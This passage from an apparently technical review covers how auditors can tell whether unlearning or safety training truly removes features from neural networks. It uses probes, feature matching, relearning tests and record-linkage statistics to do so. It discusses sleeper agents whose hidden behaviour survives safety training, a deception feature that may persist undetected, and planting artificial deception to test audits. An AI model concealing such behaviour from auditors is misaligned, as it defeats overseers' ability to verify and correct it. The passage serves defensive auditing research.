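Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several unlearning methods rely partly on making the forgotten class's bias, a constant added to its score, strongly negative. The network then rarely chooses that class, whatever the activations contain.

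However, Gao and colleagues also trained a network from scratch without the forgotten class, and a new linear classifier still recognised the class from that network's activations 77% of the time. This can happen because activations that separate nine kinds of photograph tend to separate a tenth as well, and the new classifier is trained with the missing label. When the researchers removed one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored 85% on this test and the original network scored 75%.

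A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a feature survived until we compare it with the accuracy for the retrained network. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10 forgotten | Tiny ImageNet, 20 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 76% | 66% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77% | 61% | 30% |
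| Unlearned with random labels | 92% | 72% | 58% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 75% | 67% | 57% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 67% | 62% | 55% |

On Tiny ImageNet, all three unlearned networks score at least 24 points higher than the retrained one, which is good evidence that they kept some of what they were meant to forget. The 75% after SCRUB on CIFAR-10 does not show the same, because it is slightly below what a network with nothing to forget would score.

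Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks in language models, though with a weaker comparison. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, they trained a small decoder on each layer's activations to write out the forgotten answers. In one example, the question asked for the year of a celebrity's party. Unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B gave wrong years, but decoders on layer 28 still produced the right one, 2005. RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous topics towards a random direction, had looked robust under linear probes that only had to choose between answers, but decoders that wrote whole answers recovered much more.

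Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that clean outputs can't rule out hidden knowledge, even in principle. A language model chooses its next token from a list of scores, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(V + c\,\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(V)$$

Suppose moving the final activations along some direction $v$ shifts all the scores equally, except for differences of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the secret, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the text so far, and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for each value of the secret. Under the proof's assumptions about noise, the information about the secret that reaches the output satisfies

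$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The lower bound on the information in the activations doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. An update can therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero, so that the output reveals nothing about what the model stores along $v$. The theorem shows that this is possible, and the decoders are evidence that something similar actually happens.

The main comparisons don't include a retrained model, so some of the apparent leakage may not come from memory. The researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%. One of their benchmarks, TOFU, has 20 questions about each of its invented authors. A decoder trained on 16 questions about an author can probably predict the answers to some of the other four.

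### Comparing features with a retrained model

A probe can read a property by combining other features, so the next question is whether the features themselves match those of a retrained model. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) first explains why this matters when the outputs already agree.

Suppose an unlearned and a retrained network give identical outputs, and someone takes one training step on the last layer only, using input $x_i$. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations that feed the last layer, $\eta$ the step size and $g_i$ the gradient at the output. The prediction for any other input $x_j$ then changes by

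$$\Delta f(x_j) = -\eta\, g_i\, \big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big)$$

How much a training step on one question changes the answer to another depends on how similar the two questions' activations are. Suppose two questions about a forgotten topic have perpendicular activations in the retrained network but still have identical activations in the unlearned network. A step on the first question then doesn't change the answer to the second in the retrained network, but it changes both answers equally in the unlearned one. Teaching the unlearned network one forgotten answer could therefore bring back the other.

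Dolgova and colleagues prove that if we take such a step on each input in turn and add up the squared disagreements, scaled for step size and gradient, the total is

$$\big\|\Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^\top - \Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^\top\big\|_F^2$$

Each row of $\Phi$ holds one input's activations, so the expression compares the two networks' tables of dot products. The networks' outputs will still agree after every such step only if the tables are identical.

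To measure the difference in features, Dolgova and colleagues trained sets of 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They ran a fixed set of images through each network and extracted the main patterns of variation in its activations. Each pattern is a list of responses to the images, much like a latent's firing pattern. They grouped similar patterns from the 20 retrained networks and counted each group as one feature, with an average strength $w_t$. Then they looked for the pattern in any of the unlearned networks that correlated best with it. If the best correlation is $\rho_t$ and the threshold for a match is $\gamma$, the penalty for that feature and the overall discrepancy are

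$$d_t = \sqrt{1 - \min\!\left(1, \frac{\rho_t}{\gamma}\right)^{2}}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.8, a best correlation of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.87, and a correlation above 0.8 has none. This penalty is gentler than the single cut-offs that made latents appear to vanish in earlier examples.

The calculation can start from the retrained networks to find *missing* features, which retraining would have produced but unlearning did not. It can also start from the unlearned networks to find *extraneous* features, which those networks have but retraining would not have produced. For example, a deception feature would be extraneous if it survived unlearning but a retrained model would lack it.

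This is still a matching procedure, and it is lenient because it counts a feature as found if any pattern in any of the 20 networks resembles it. This creates many opportunities for false matches and does not account for how often the feature recurs.

The main experiment used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. Most did well on the standard tests, but none produced features close to those of the retrained networks on images from the forgotten classes. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights, left the features almost as they were in the original network. Other methods changed the features a lot without bringing them nearer to those of the retrained networks. An auditor who measured only the amount of change would have rated those methods best, even though much of the change was damage.

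That damage lowers accuracy when someone reuses the network for a new task. Dolgova and colleagues trained new last layers to recognise flowers. The retrained networks reached 90% accuracy, while the networks unlearned with random labels, which had the most missing features, reached 75%. The original network, before any unlearning, reached almost 90% and had fewer missing features than any of the unlearned ones. A low count of missing features is therefore evidence of removal only if the count of extraneous features is also low.

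For SalUn, one of the eight methods, the researchers also tried adding the missing features back. This recovered most of the lost flower accuracy, while adding random features did not. Removing the extraneous features as well brought the network's behaviour after relearning closer to that of the retrained networks. Part of this improvement came from the removal alone, since a smaller improvement also appeared when the added features were random.

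### Deletion can require new features

Dolgova and colleagues use a deliberately artificial dataset to prove that correct unlearning does not always mean removing a few features and keeping the rest.

Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three numbers. The first is a shortcut that always has the same sign as the label. The product of the other two agrees with the label in the data to keep and has the opposite sign in the data to forget. The forgotten examples are only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, but their products are larger in proportion, so over the full dataset the two groups cancel:

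$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\varepsilon \;-\; \varepsilon\cdot(1-\varepsilon) = 0$$

A small network trained on all the data learns the shortcut but never learns the product. Without the forgotten examples, the product predicts the label, and a network trained from scratch on the remaining data comes to rely on the product so heavily that the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This holds however small $\varepsilon$ is.

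Unlearning with random labels settles at the wrong balance, with the shortcut $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ times as strong as the product, or about 50 times if 1% of the data was deleted. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the deleted examples, eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

Real networks showed a milder version of the same thing. After retraining without the 20 classes, some original features disappeared and others emerged, in roughly equal amounts. So an auditor who finds new latents with no old counterpart after unlearning shouldn't take them as a sign of failure, since some may be features the model ought to have gained.

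### When no retrained model exists

Given these results, a retrained model is the right comparison for all three senses of survival. Training is partly random, so one retrained model isn't quite enough. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses as its reference the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. Dolgova and colleagues approximated that distribution with 20 networks, but nobody could afford to do the same for a large language model.

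Some benchmarks, such as TOFU, supply a retrained model. As Yoon and colleagues describe, TOFU's main measure compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer correct answers to wrong ones, and tests whether the two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. Several later studies used TOFU but left out the retrained model and counted any failure to give the answer as forgetting. This scoring favours a model that refuses every question over a retrained model, which will sometimes guess partly right.

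Unlearning often targets an ability rather than a specific set of training examples. WMDP, a widely used benchmark of questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats, measures whether a model has lost an ability that no particular part of the training data corresponds to. Deception is similar, since nobody could list every text that taught a model about lying.

Unlearning methods that take little compute may also be unable to match a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers models trained in several stages, as most language models are. It concludes that an unlearning method can't match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forgotten data and has no information about the order in which the model learned things.

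For some kinds of knowledge, models trained on filtered data are a usable substitute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) came with a family of 6.9-billion-parameter language models, some trained on all the data and others on data with unwanted content filtered out to different degrees. An auditor could run a matching procedure between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models and count how often it links a latent for the filtered topic to one in a filtered model. If such links are common, a link from the same procedure can't show that the feature survived unlearning in another model. Filters are imperfect, so a few of the links may be real.

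### What comes back with further training

Researchers test whether a hidden ability is still usable by training the model a little more and measuring how quickly the ability returns. They call this relearning. This differs slightly from testing whether a feature is in use, because a model might never use the feature in normal operation but still recover it after a minor update.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open language model. One method lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One pass of fine-tuning on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%. Fine-tuning on text about other subjects also restored forgotten knowledge, though more slowly.

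Fast recovery on the forgotten text can overstate how much a model retained, because a model that had never seen the text would also learn something from it. Slow recovery can also mislead. When Xu, Yue and colleagues made many unlearning requests in a row with aggressive settings, some models lost their general abilities along with the target and regained neither. Such a model would pass a relearning test only because it was broken. The researchers call targeted forgetting that can't be reversed "exceptionally challenging", though they found one case that seemed to achieve it.

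In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English only as a control. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared, from its outputs, to have forgotten Korean.

Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model and the third model had almost the same outputs but different starting weights, so the faster relearning must have come from something still in the bilingual model's weights. The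 researchers got the same result when the lost ability was multiplication and division. This result fits Dolgova and colleagues' argument about a single training step, although here the whole network could change.

The third model also suggests a remedy. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods and then trained a network with random weights to copy the result, a process called distillation. The copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A cheaper version starts from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model:

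$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (almost a new network). At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. Most of these tests used small models and artificial tasks, but the method also improved robustness on WMDP.

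Distillation makes features harder to follow, however. If the student network starts from random weights, its neuron numbers don't correspond to the teacher's, and its features need not lie in the same directions. A frozen dictionary would be useless, and an auditor who matched features by direction would think they had all disappeared. To find a deception feature that the teacher passed on through its outputs, the auditor would have to match it by its firing pattern.

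### Safety training compared with unlearning

Safety training usually teaches a model what to say and doesn't try to remove what it knows. Hubinger and colleagues had already shown how much the two can differ, using sleeper agents whose hidden behaviour survived such training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) directly compared safety training with trying to remove what a model knows.

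The researchers used a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors, and tried to make it forget ten of them. Two of the four methods were kinds of safety training. One taught the model to say it didn't know, and the other taught it to prefer a refusal to the real answer. The remaining two were unlearning methods, which lowered the probability of the text the model was meant to forget. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on harmless questions about other authors.

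The safety-trained models were quicker than the unlearned models to stop giving the names they were supposed to forget, but they recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. The unlearned models also recovered some names, at consistently lower rates. The names were invented and didn't appear in the fine-tuning data, so a model that had lost them could not have relearned them. Recovering them is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge survived, even without a retrained model for comparison. The test involved only ten authors and one benchmark, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other knowledge.

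Unlearning also did less than it first appeared to. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that it suppressed the usual wording of an answer more than the name the answer contained. When they supplied the opening words of the answer, one unlearned model completed it with the name it had been trained to forget about 90% of the time.

There is less direct evidence about individual safety features. In Chopra's experiments on Gemma 3 1B, safety training changed the raw activations less than training on logic or arithmetic did. In layer 7, one direction accounted for 89% of the variance in the change. This is consistent with the model learning to refuse and otherwise keeping its features, but it could also have lost a few rare ones. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments show the effect of additional safety training, not of the first round.

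Unlearning also seems to act late in the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning in five languages. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, though similarity dropped slightly more for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. This suggests the model still processes the forgotten content much as before until near the output. But raw similarity can miss changes in individual features, as Chopra's latents showed, so some features in those early layers may have changed more than the activations did.

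### The case for removal, and for not needing it

Some methods do reduce what others can recover from a model. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains decoders to read the forgotten text from several layers while training the model to defeat them:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) \Big]$$

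The last term is the loss of the best decoders $\phi^*$ over the chosen layers $L_p$, so the objective improves when those decoders fail. On a benchmark of news articles, models treated with PARS scored 27 for reproducing forgotten text word for word after relearning, compared with 41 for models treated with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe this as a 61% reduction, but the reduction calculated from the scores is 35%. On TOFU, PARS was no more resistant to relearning than NPO, a standard method.

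Hatami and colleagues edit the weights directly. They find the directions $Q$ that represent the forgotten class and not the others, and reduce the next layer's response to them:

$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, Q Q^\top)$$

Across several image datasets, this came closer to retraining than some earlier methods did. Before unlearning, Yoon, Hong and colleagues wrote many rewordings of the questions to be forgotten. After enough unlearning steps, the model no longer produced the names, even when given the start of the answer.

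Gao and colleagues tied the last layer's weights to the class averages, so that a method could no longer succeed by turning one vector away. With an unlearning method called UNSIR, this cut the new classifier's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85% to 31%. With random labels, the network itself still recognised the forgotten class 81% of the time. The 31% isn't clearly a success, because a retrained network scores 77%. A score so far below that may mean the method also destroyed general features, the kind of loss that made Dolgova and colleagues' networks perform worse on flowers.

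Dictionary-based methods, such as *CRISP* (2025), use a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress an unwanted concept. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that editing chosen features doesn't guarantee that the information is gone from the rest of the activations. An auditor also shouldn't check the result with the dictionary that guided the edit, because the edit will have made its latents for the concept look inactive. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't check PARS with the decoders it trains against.

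Another defence of current methods is that removal may be unnecessary. A representation that no longer affects anything the model does may be harmless, and erasing it could remove a useful ability, such as recognising scams. Yoon and colleagues regard refusal and suppression as legitimate aims in their own right. On this view, the auditor of a closed model should test whether anyone can elicit the behaviour from the deployed model, and ignore dormant representations.

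That is a reasonable standard for one fixed checkpoint. Dolgova and colleagues reply that harmlessness generally doesn't last, because once someone retrains the last layer, differences that had no effect on the output can start to matter. Developers update models constantly, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. The argument for this standard is therefore weakest for open models and strongest for a developer who keeps the weights private and repeats the tests after every update.

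### Tests that together would support "gone"

No single experiment in this section could show that a feature is gone, but several together could provide good evidence that it is. Where possible, each test should compare the updated model with a reference model that never learned what the update was meant to remove, either a retrained model or one trained on filtered data.

| Test | Result that supports "gone" | What the test would miss alone |
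|---|---|---|
| Outputs on many differently worded prompts | The model answers as the reference model does | Knowledge that a refusal or a change in the last layer only hides |
| New probes, including decoders that write whole answers | They read no more than they do from the reference model | Information in a form that these probes can't read |
| Matching against several new dictionaries | No latent or small group of latents succeeds the old one, although the same-model control finds a successor | A feature too rare for the new dictionaries to include |
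| Steering along the old direction, also after correcting for rotation | The behaviour changes no more than in the reference model | A feature spread over several directions, or one that the correction handles badly |
| Brief further training, on data with and without the forgotten content | The ability returns no faster than the reference model learns it | Recovery from kinds of data that nobody tried |
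| Unrelated abilities and features | They match the reference model's | The target itself, since this test only rules out general damage |

The tests are most useful when they disagree. If the outputs no longer show the feature but the model relearns it quickly, the update probably hid it. If probes can read a property but relearning is slow and steering does nothing, the probes may be combining other features, as they did in the networks that had never seen the forgotten class. If no test recovers the feature but unrelated abilities have also dropped, the update may have damaged the model generally.

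No reference model can exist for a feature like deception, but the auditor can build a stand-in. They make two copies of the model from before the update, plant an artificial form of deception in one, and keep the other as the reference. They then apply the same unlearning or safety training to the copy with the planted deception and run all six tests on both copies. The planted behaviour will be newer and probably shallower than anything the model learned in pretraining, so it should be easier to remove. If the training doesn't remove it, the auditor has little reason to believe that the training removed the real feature.

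## How often would matching errors hide a surviving feature?

Suppose an auditor searches the new dictionary for a successor to latent 4,012, the deception latent, and finds no link. Safety training may have removed the feature, or the procedure may have missed it. The chance that it survived depends on three numbers:

- $\pi$, the chance of survival before the auditor ran the procedure
- $\beta$, the chance that a surviving feature ends up with no link
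- $\alpha$, the chance that a removed feature gets a false link

A feature survives and has no link with probability $\pi\beta$. It disappears and has no link with probability $(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{survived} \mid \text{no link}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

If half of 1,000 features survive, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then 50 of the 500 surviving features and 475 of the 500 removed ones have no link. About 10% of the features that seem to have disappeared (50 of 525) are therefore still there. With $\beta = 0.7$, the share is 42% (350 of 825). The table gives the chance of survival for other values, again with $\alpha = 0.05$.

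| Chance of survival beforehand | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| 80% | 30% | 56% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

The value of 0.7 is a pessimistic case, taken from the Llama dictionaries in which only 30% of latents had a match under a different seed. A strong, well-studied feature may have a match more often. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more dictionaries had better explanations on average, so an auditor who chose latent 4,012 for its clear meaning probably chose a fairly repeatable one. But the 30% comes from an unchanged model, and an update will usually make matching harder.

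With $\beta = 0.7$, finding a link multiplies the odds of survival by $0.3/0.05 = 6$, while finding no link multiplies them by only $0.7/0.95 \approx 0.74$. The procedure can therefore give reasonable evidence that a feature survived but very little evidence that it is gone.

The prior probability that the feature survived matters just as much. Unlearning often leaves much of its target in the network, so a prior of 80% is not extreme for a deception feature after safety training. For a failure to find a link to lower that probability below 5%, the auditor would need a $\beta$ of about 1%. The lowest rate in the earlier comparisons of separate dictionaries was 8%, for a small dictionary of an unchanged model. A routine update such as quantization probably leaves nearly every feature in place, so an auditor who finds no link after one should first suspect the matching procedure.

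Veterinary epidemiologists use the same formula to judge whether a region is free of a cattle disease. They usually set $\alpha$ to zero, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). An auditor could also set $\alpha$ to zero by reviewing every link for a safety-relevant latent.

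### Larger dictionaries and longer chains

A larger dictionary gives a removed feature more chances to find a false partner. If each of $K$ candidates has an independent chance $q$ of a false link, then

$$\alpha = 1-(1-q)^K$$

With $q$ at one in a million, $\alpha$ is about 6% for 65,536 candidates and 63% for a million. To keep $\alpha$ steady, $q$ must fall in inverse proportion to the dictionary's size. Dasylva and colleagues' model for linked files similarly requires the expected number of false links per record to stay bounded however large the files become. An auditor can lower $q$ by raising the threshold for a link, but this also raises $\beta$.

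False links affect $\beta$ as well. Some surviving features lose their true successor and pick up a false one, so they don't appear among the unlinked. If this happens to them as often as it happens to removed features, then $\beta = m(1-\alpha)$, where $m$ is the missed-match rate, and $\alpha$ cancels out:

$$P(\text{survived} \mid \text{no link}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + 1 - \pi}$$

With $m = 0.7$ and $\pi = 0.5$, this gives 41%, compared with 42% before. A high $\alpha$ therefore causes errors mainly among linked features, where it makes removed features look present.

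Each checkpoint added to a chain is another chance to miss a match. If each of six links independently misses 10% of surviving features, the chain loses $1-0.9^6 = 47\%$ of them. With $\pi = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a feature whose chain breaks still has a 33% chance of having survived, compared with 10% when a single comparison finds no match. For the whole chain to lose only 10%, each link could miss at most 1.7%.

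Extra comparisons make matching errors less likely to hide a surviving feature. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, point out that a missed link between two records may not matter if both link to a third. An auditor could match each checkpoint with the next one and also with the one after that. If each link had an independent 10% chance of being missed, the auditor would lose the feature only about 2.5% of the time. In practice the misses won't be independent, because a dictionary that never learned the feature breaks every link to its checkpoint, and if that checkpoint is the final one, extra comparisons can't recover the feature.

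Audit results also go out of date. *Combining information from surveys of several species* describes estimating each year whether a tapeworm was present in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway. Each estimate starts from the previous year's result and adds the chance that the parasite has arrived since. Similarly, if a feature has a 10% chance of having survived and the next round of fine-tuning has a 10% chance of restoring it, the auditor should begin the next audit with a $0.1 + 0.1 - 0.01 = 19\%$ probability that the feature is present.

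### When no feature in a batch has a link

An auditor may want to know how often a training method leaves features intact, rather than what happened to one latent. Suppose the training targeted 60 features and the procedure found no link for any of them. If a share $s$ of features survive such training, and we ignore false links, the chance of this result is

$$\big(1 - s(1-\beta)\big)^{60}$$

With $\beta = 0.7$, this probability falls to 5% when $s$ is about 16%. (The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size gives 17%.) A perfect-looking result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that leaves one feature in six intact. With $\beta = 0.1$, the upper limit on $s$ would be about 5%.

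Meletis and colleagues describe how veterinary surveyors first choose a low prevalence that their survey ought to detect, called the design prevalence. Before testing, the surveyors then calculate how likely the survey would be to find nothing if the disease were that common. An auditor who wanted to rule out a survival rate of 5% with $\beta = 0.7$ would need to check about 200 targeted features and find no links for any of them.

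These calculations treat the features as independent, but targeted features may survive or disappear together. Suppose the 60 features form 20 groups of three, and the procedure either finds all three features in each group or misses all three. That leaves only 20 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 16% to 46%. Veterinary surveys have a similar problem because infected animals cluster within farms.

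False links also make a batch with no links unlikely. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the procedure would link about three of the 60 features even if all of them were gone, and it would find no links at all only 5% of the time. The auditor will therefore usually have a few links to review, and the result depends on those reviews.

### When the training itself breaks the match

The hardest problem is that $\beta$ is likely to be highest for the features that the training targets. The procedure compares each latent's direction and the passages that activate it, and safety training aimed at deception may change both for the deception latent.

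Suppose the procedure misses 10% of surviving features overall, but 60% of those that the training targeted. If only 20 of the dictionary's 65,536 features were targeted, they barely affect the average. An auditor who found no match for the deception feature and used the average miss rate would report a 10% chance that it survived. The correct figure, with $\pi = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, is 39%. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* describes the same problem in linking people's records. Uneven errors can substantially bias a result even when the overall error rate is low, and the small groups that interest researchers most are often the worst affected.

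Medical records contain a close parallel, in which the event researchers wanted to measure interfered with the information they needed to measure it. In *Linking a European cohort of children born with congenital anomalies*, Loane, Given and colleagues (2021) linked disease registers to official records to find out which children had died. Babies who died in their first week had 3.4 times the odds of having no link. One reason is that a country can take several days to assign an identity number, so some babies died before they had one.

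In Wales, the linkage covered 99.7% of 18,188 children, but 49 of the 60 it missed had died. It therefore missed about 6% of the known deaths but less than 0.1% of the other children.

Some of the registries could link only to death records, so they couldn't tell a living child from a dead one whose link had failed. Loane and colleagues advise against relying on such data. Registries with access to birth records could detect failed links, since every child should have appeared in those records. An auditor with only two dictionaries and no controls has the same problem as the registries with only death records, because the auditor can't tell whether an unmatched feature is gone or the matching failed.

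In both cases, researchers treat the absence of a link as information. Doidge and Harron note that missed links cause misclassification in such studies, but only missing data in others. German cancer registries, for example, assume that a patient is alive unless they can link a death notification. Dahm, Barnes and Kraywinkel (2023), in *Detection of missed deaths in cancer registry data to reduce bias*, classified only 0.9% of deaths as missed. Yet people with cancer appeared to be 40% more likely than the general population to live another 20 years before the researchers excluded those patients, and 49% less likely afterwards. The effect was this large because few patients actually survive for decades, while a patient whose death was missed never dies in the data.

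Statisticians face a similar problem when they check a census's coverage by matching its records to a survey. Suppose the census has 900 people, the survey has 500 and 450 are in both. The same calculation as for the two searches for successors gives an estimated population of $900 \times 500 / 450$, or 1,000, so the census covered 90% of the population. If the matching misses 5% of the true matches, the estimate rises to 1,053 and coverage appears to be 85.5%. People who have recently moved are harder to match, and a census is also more likely to miss them or count them twice, so analysts get better estimates by treating them as a separate group.

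Dasylva and colleagues estimate coverage and linkage errors together, without clerical review. They have to assume that a person's chance of being in one of the two lists doesn't depend on what the person's records contain. For features, this would mean that a latent's chance of surviving doesn't depend on its direction, firing pattern or explanation. Training that targets every latent about deception breaks this assumption because it is meant to affect latents according to what they represent.

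### How researchers correct for linkage errors

One way to correct for matching errors is to measure the error rates on people whose status is already known. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) examined a study that linked 85,203 Australian prisoners to a death index. The linkage missed 36 of 311 prisoners who had died in custody, and falsely linked 23 of 7,558 who were still alive in prison. Using these error rates, Moore and colleagues raised the estimated number of deaths from 5,137 to 5,540.

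The same correction works for features. If the procedure finds links for $L$ of $N$ features, the estimated number of survivors is

$$\hat S = \frac{L - \alpha N}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Suppose training targeted 200 features and 50 of them have links. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the corrected estimate is that 160 survived and 40 are gone, compared with 150 gone by a simple count. The estimate is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ were actually 0.5, it would fall to about 89 survivors. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, such as more survivors than features, which usually means that an error rate is wrong.

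Moore and colleagues assume that errors are equally common in every group. New Zealand researchers avoid that assumption by weighting the deaths they could link to a census record. Only 71–83% of deaths in their studies were linked, according to *Ethnic inequalities in cancer incidence and mortality*. If 80% of deaths in a group are linked, each linked death counts as 1.25 deaths. *Does Mortality Vary between Asian Subgroups in New Zealand* used weights based on age, sex, ethnicity, cause of death and several other predictors of whether a death was linked.

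An auditor could similarly weight features by layer, by firing rate and by whether the training targeted them. But the New Zealand researchers have a full list of deaths, so they can see what share of each group has links. An auditor has no list of surviving features and would have to estimate those shares from planted features. Weighting also can't help if none of the targeted features has a link, because there is nothing to weight.

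Dahm and colleagues instead looked for implausible results. They flagged elderly patients with extremely long survival times as probable missed deaths, and continued until the survival rates looked reasonable. In a test on American data with some dead patients recorded as alive, the method found only 27–38% of them and hardly corrected five-year survival. An auditor can run a similar check by looking for obvious mistakes among the features that seem to be gone. If a latent for percent signs has no successor but the model still handles percentages normally, the matching procedure probably failed. This check would reveal a procedure that matches features poorly in general, but not one that fails only on deception features.

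Better identifiers can prevent matching errors. *Developing a national birth cohort for child health research* reports that linked hospital data in England underestimated infant mortality by 16% for births before 2003. The estimates closely matched official rates for later births, after a new service began issuing health service numbers for babies. An auditor's nearest equivalent to these numbers is neuron indices, which is a reason to track neurons as well as latents.

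Comparisons between groups can be more reliable than absolute rates. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* found that unlinked deaths in the Swiss National Cohort affected absolute death rates but not the relative risks between groups. Suppose one training method leaves 80 of 100 features intact and another leaves 40. With $\beta = 0.7$ for both and no false links, an auditor would find 24 links for the first and 12 for the second, which is the correct ratio. But if the second method also rotates features more, so that its $\beta$ is 0.85, the auditor would find only 6 links for it. It would then seem to leave a quarter as many features intact as the first method, when it actually leaves half as many.

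For an audit of one safety-relevant feature, the best available correction is to measure $\beta$ on planted features that went through the same safety training. The auditor needs a way other than matching to confirm which planted features survived. Steering along the old direction would mostly confirm features that had not rotated. Those are the easiest to match, so the measured $\beta$ would be too low. Checking whether the planted behaviour returns quickly with further training would avoid this particular bias.

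If the auditor can't measure $\beta$ for targeted features at all, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Doidge and Harron say that simple best and worst cases are often enough. With $\pi = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 give a 10–49% chance that the feature survived. At the upper end, the search barely changes the initial estimate of 50%.

### How much a second test helps

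A second test reduces the chance of missing a surviving feature only to the extent that it detects features the first test misses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from cancer diagnosis. A test for blood in stool detected nine of ten bowel cancers. If a repeat test made independent errors, we would expect at least one of the two tests to detect 99% of cancers. The repeat missed the same cancer, so the two tests together still detected only 90%. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the example shows that repeating a test can fail to improve detection.

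If two tests miss surviving features at rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss is

$$\beta_{12} = \beta_1\beta_2 + \rho\sqrt{\beta_1(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_2(1-\beta_2)}$$

Suppose half of the features survive, each test misses 30% of surviving features, and 5% of removed features appear to be present on at least one test. If only one test is run and it finds nothing, there is a 24% chance that the feature survived. The table shows the chance after both tests find nothing.

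| Correlation between errors | Both tests miss a surviving feature | Chance that the feature survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 24% |

If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second test misses 65% of the surviving features that the first one missed, compared with 30% of all surviving features.

Training more dictionaries is therefore a weak second test. If we set $\beta = 0.35$, the share of Pythia latents missing from all eight other dictionaries, with $\pi = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, there is still a 27% chance that the feature survived after eight failed searches. An auditor who assumed independent errors would put this chance at about 1%.

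*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they rely on different biology, such as visible tissue damage and the presence of a microbe's DNA. For features, matching by decoder direction and steering along the old direction both fail if the feature has rotated. Measuring relearning speed doesn't require knowing the direction, so it is a better test to pair with either one, though both tests in the pair might still miss a weak feature.

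If there are enough planted features, the auditor can run both tests on those that survived and count how many both tests miss, instead of guessing the correlation. Without such data, Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying a range of correlations.

### What to report beside "removed"

An audit report that describes a feature as removed should also state:

- whether "removed" means that the feature is no longer readable, represented or in use, and which checkpoints the auditor compared
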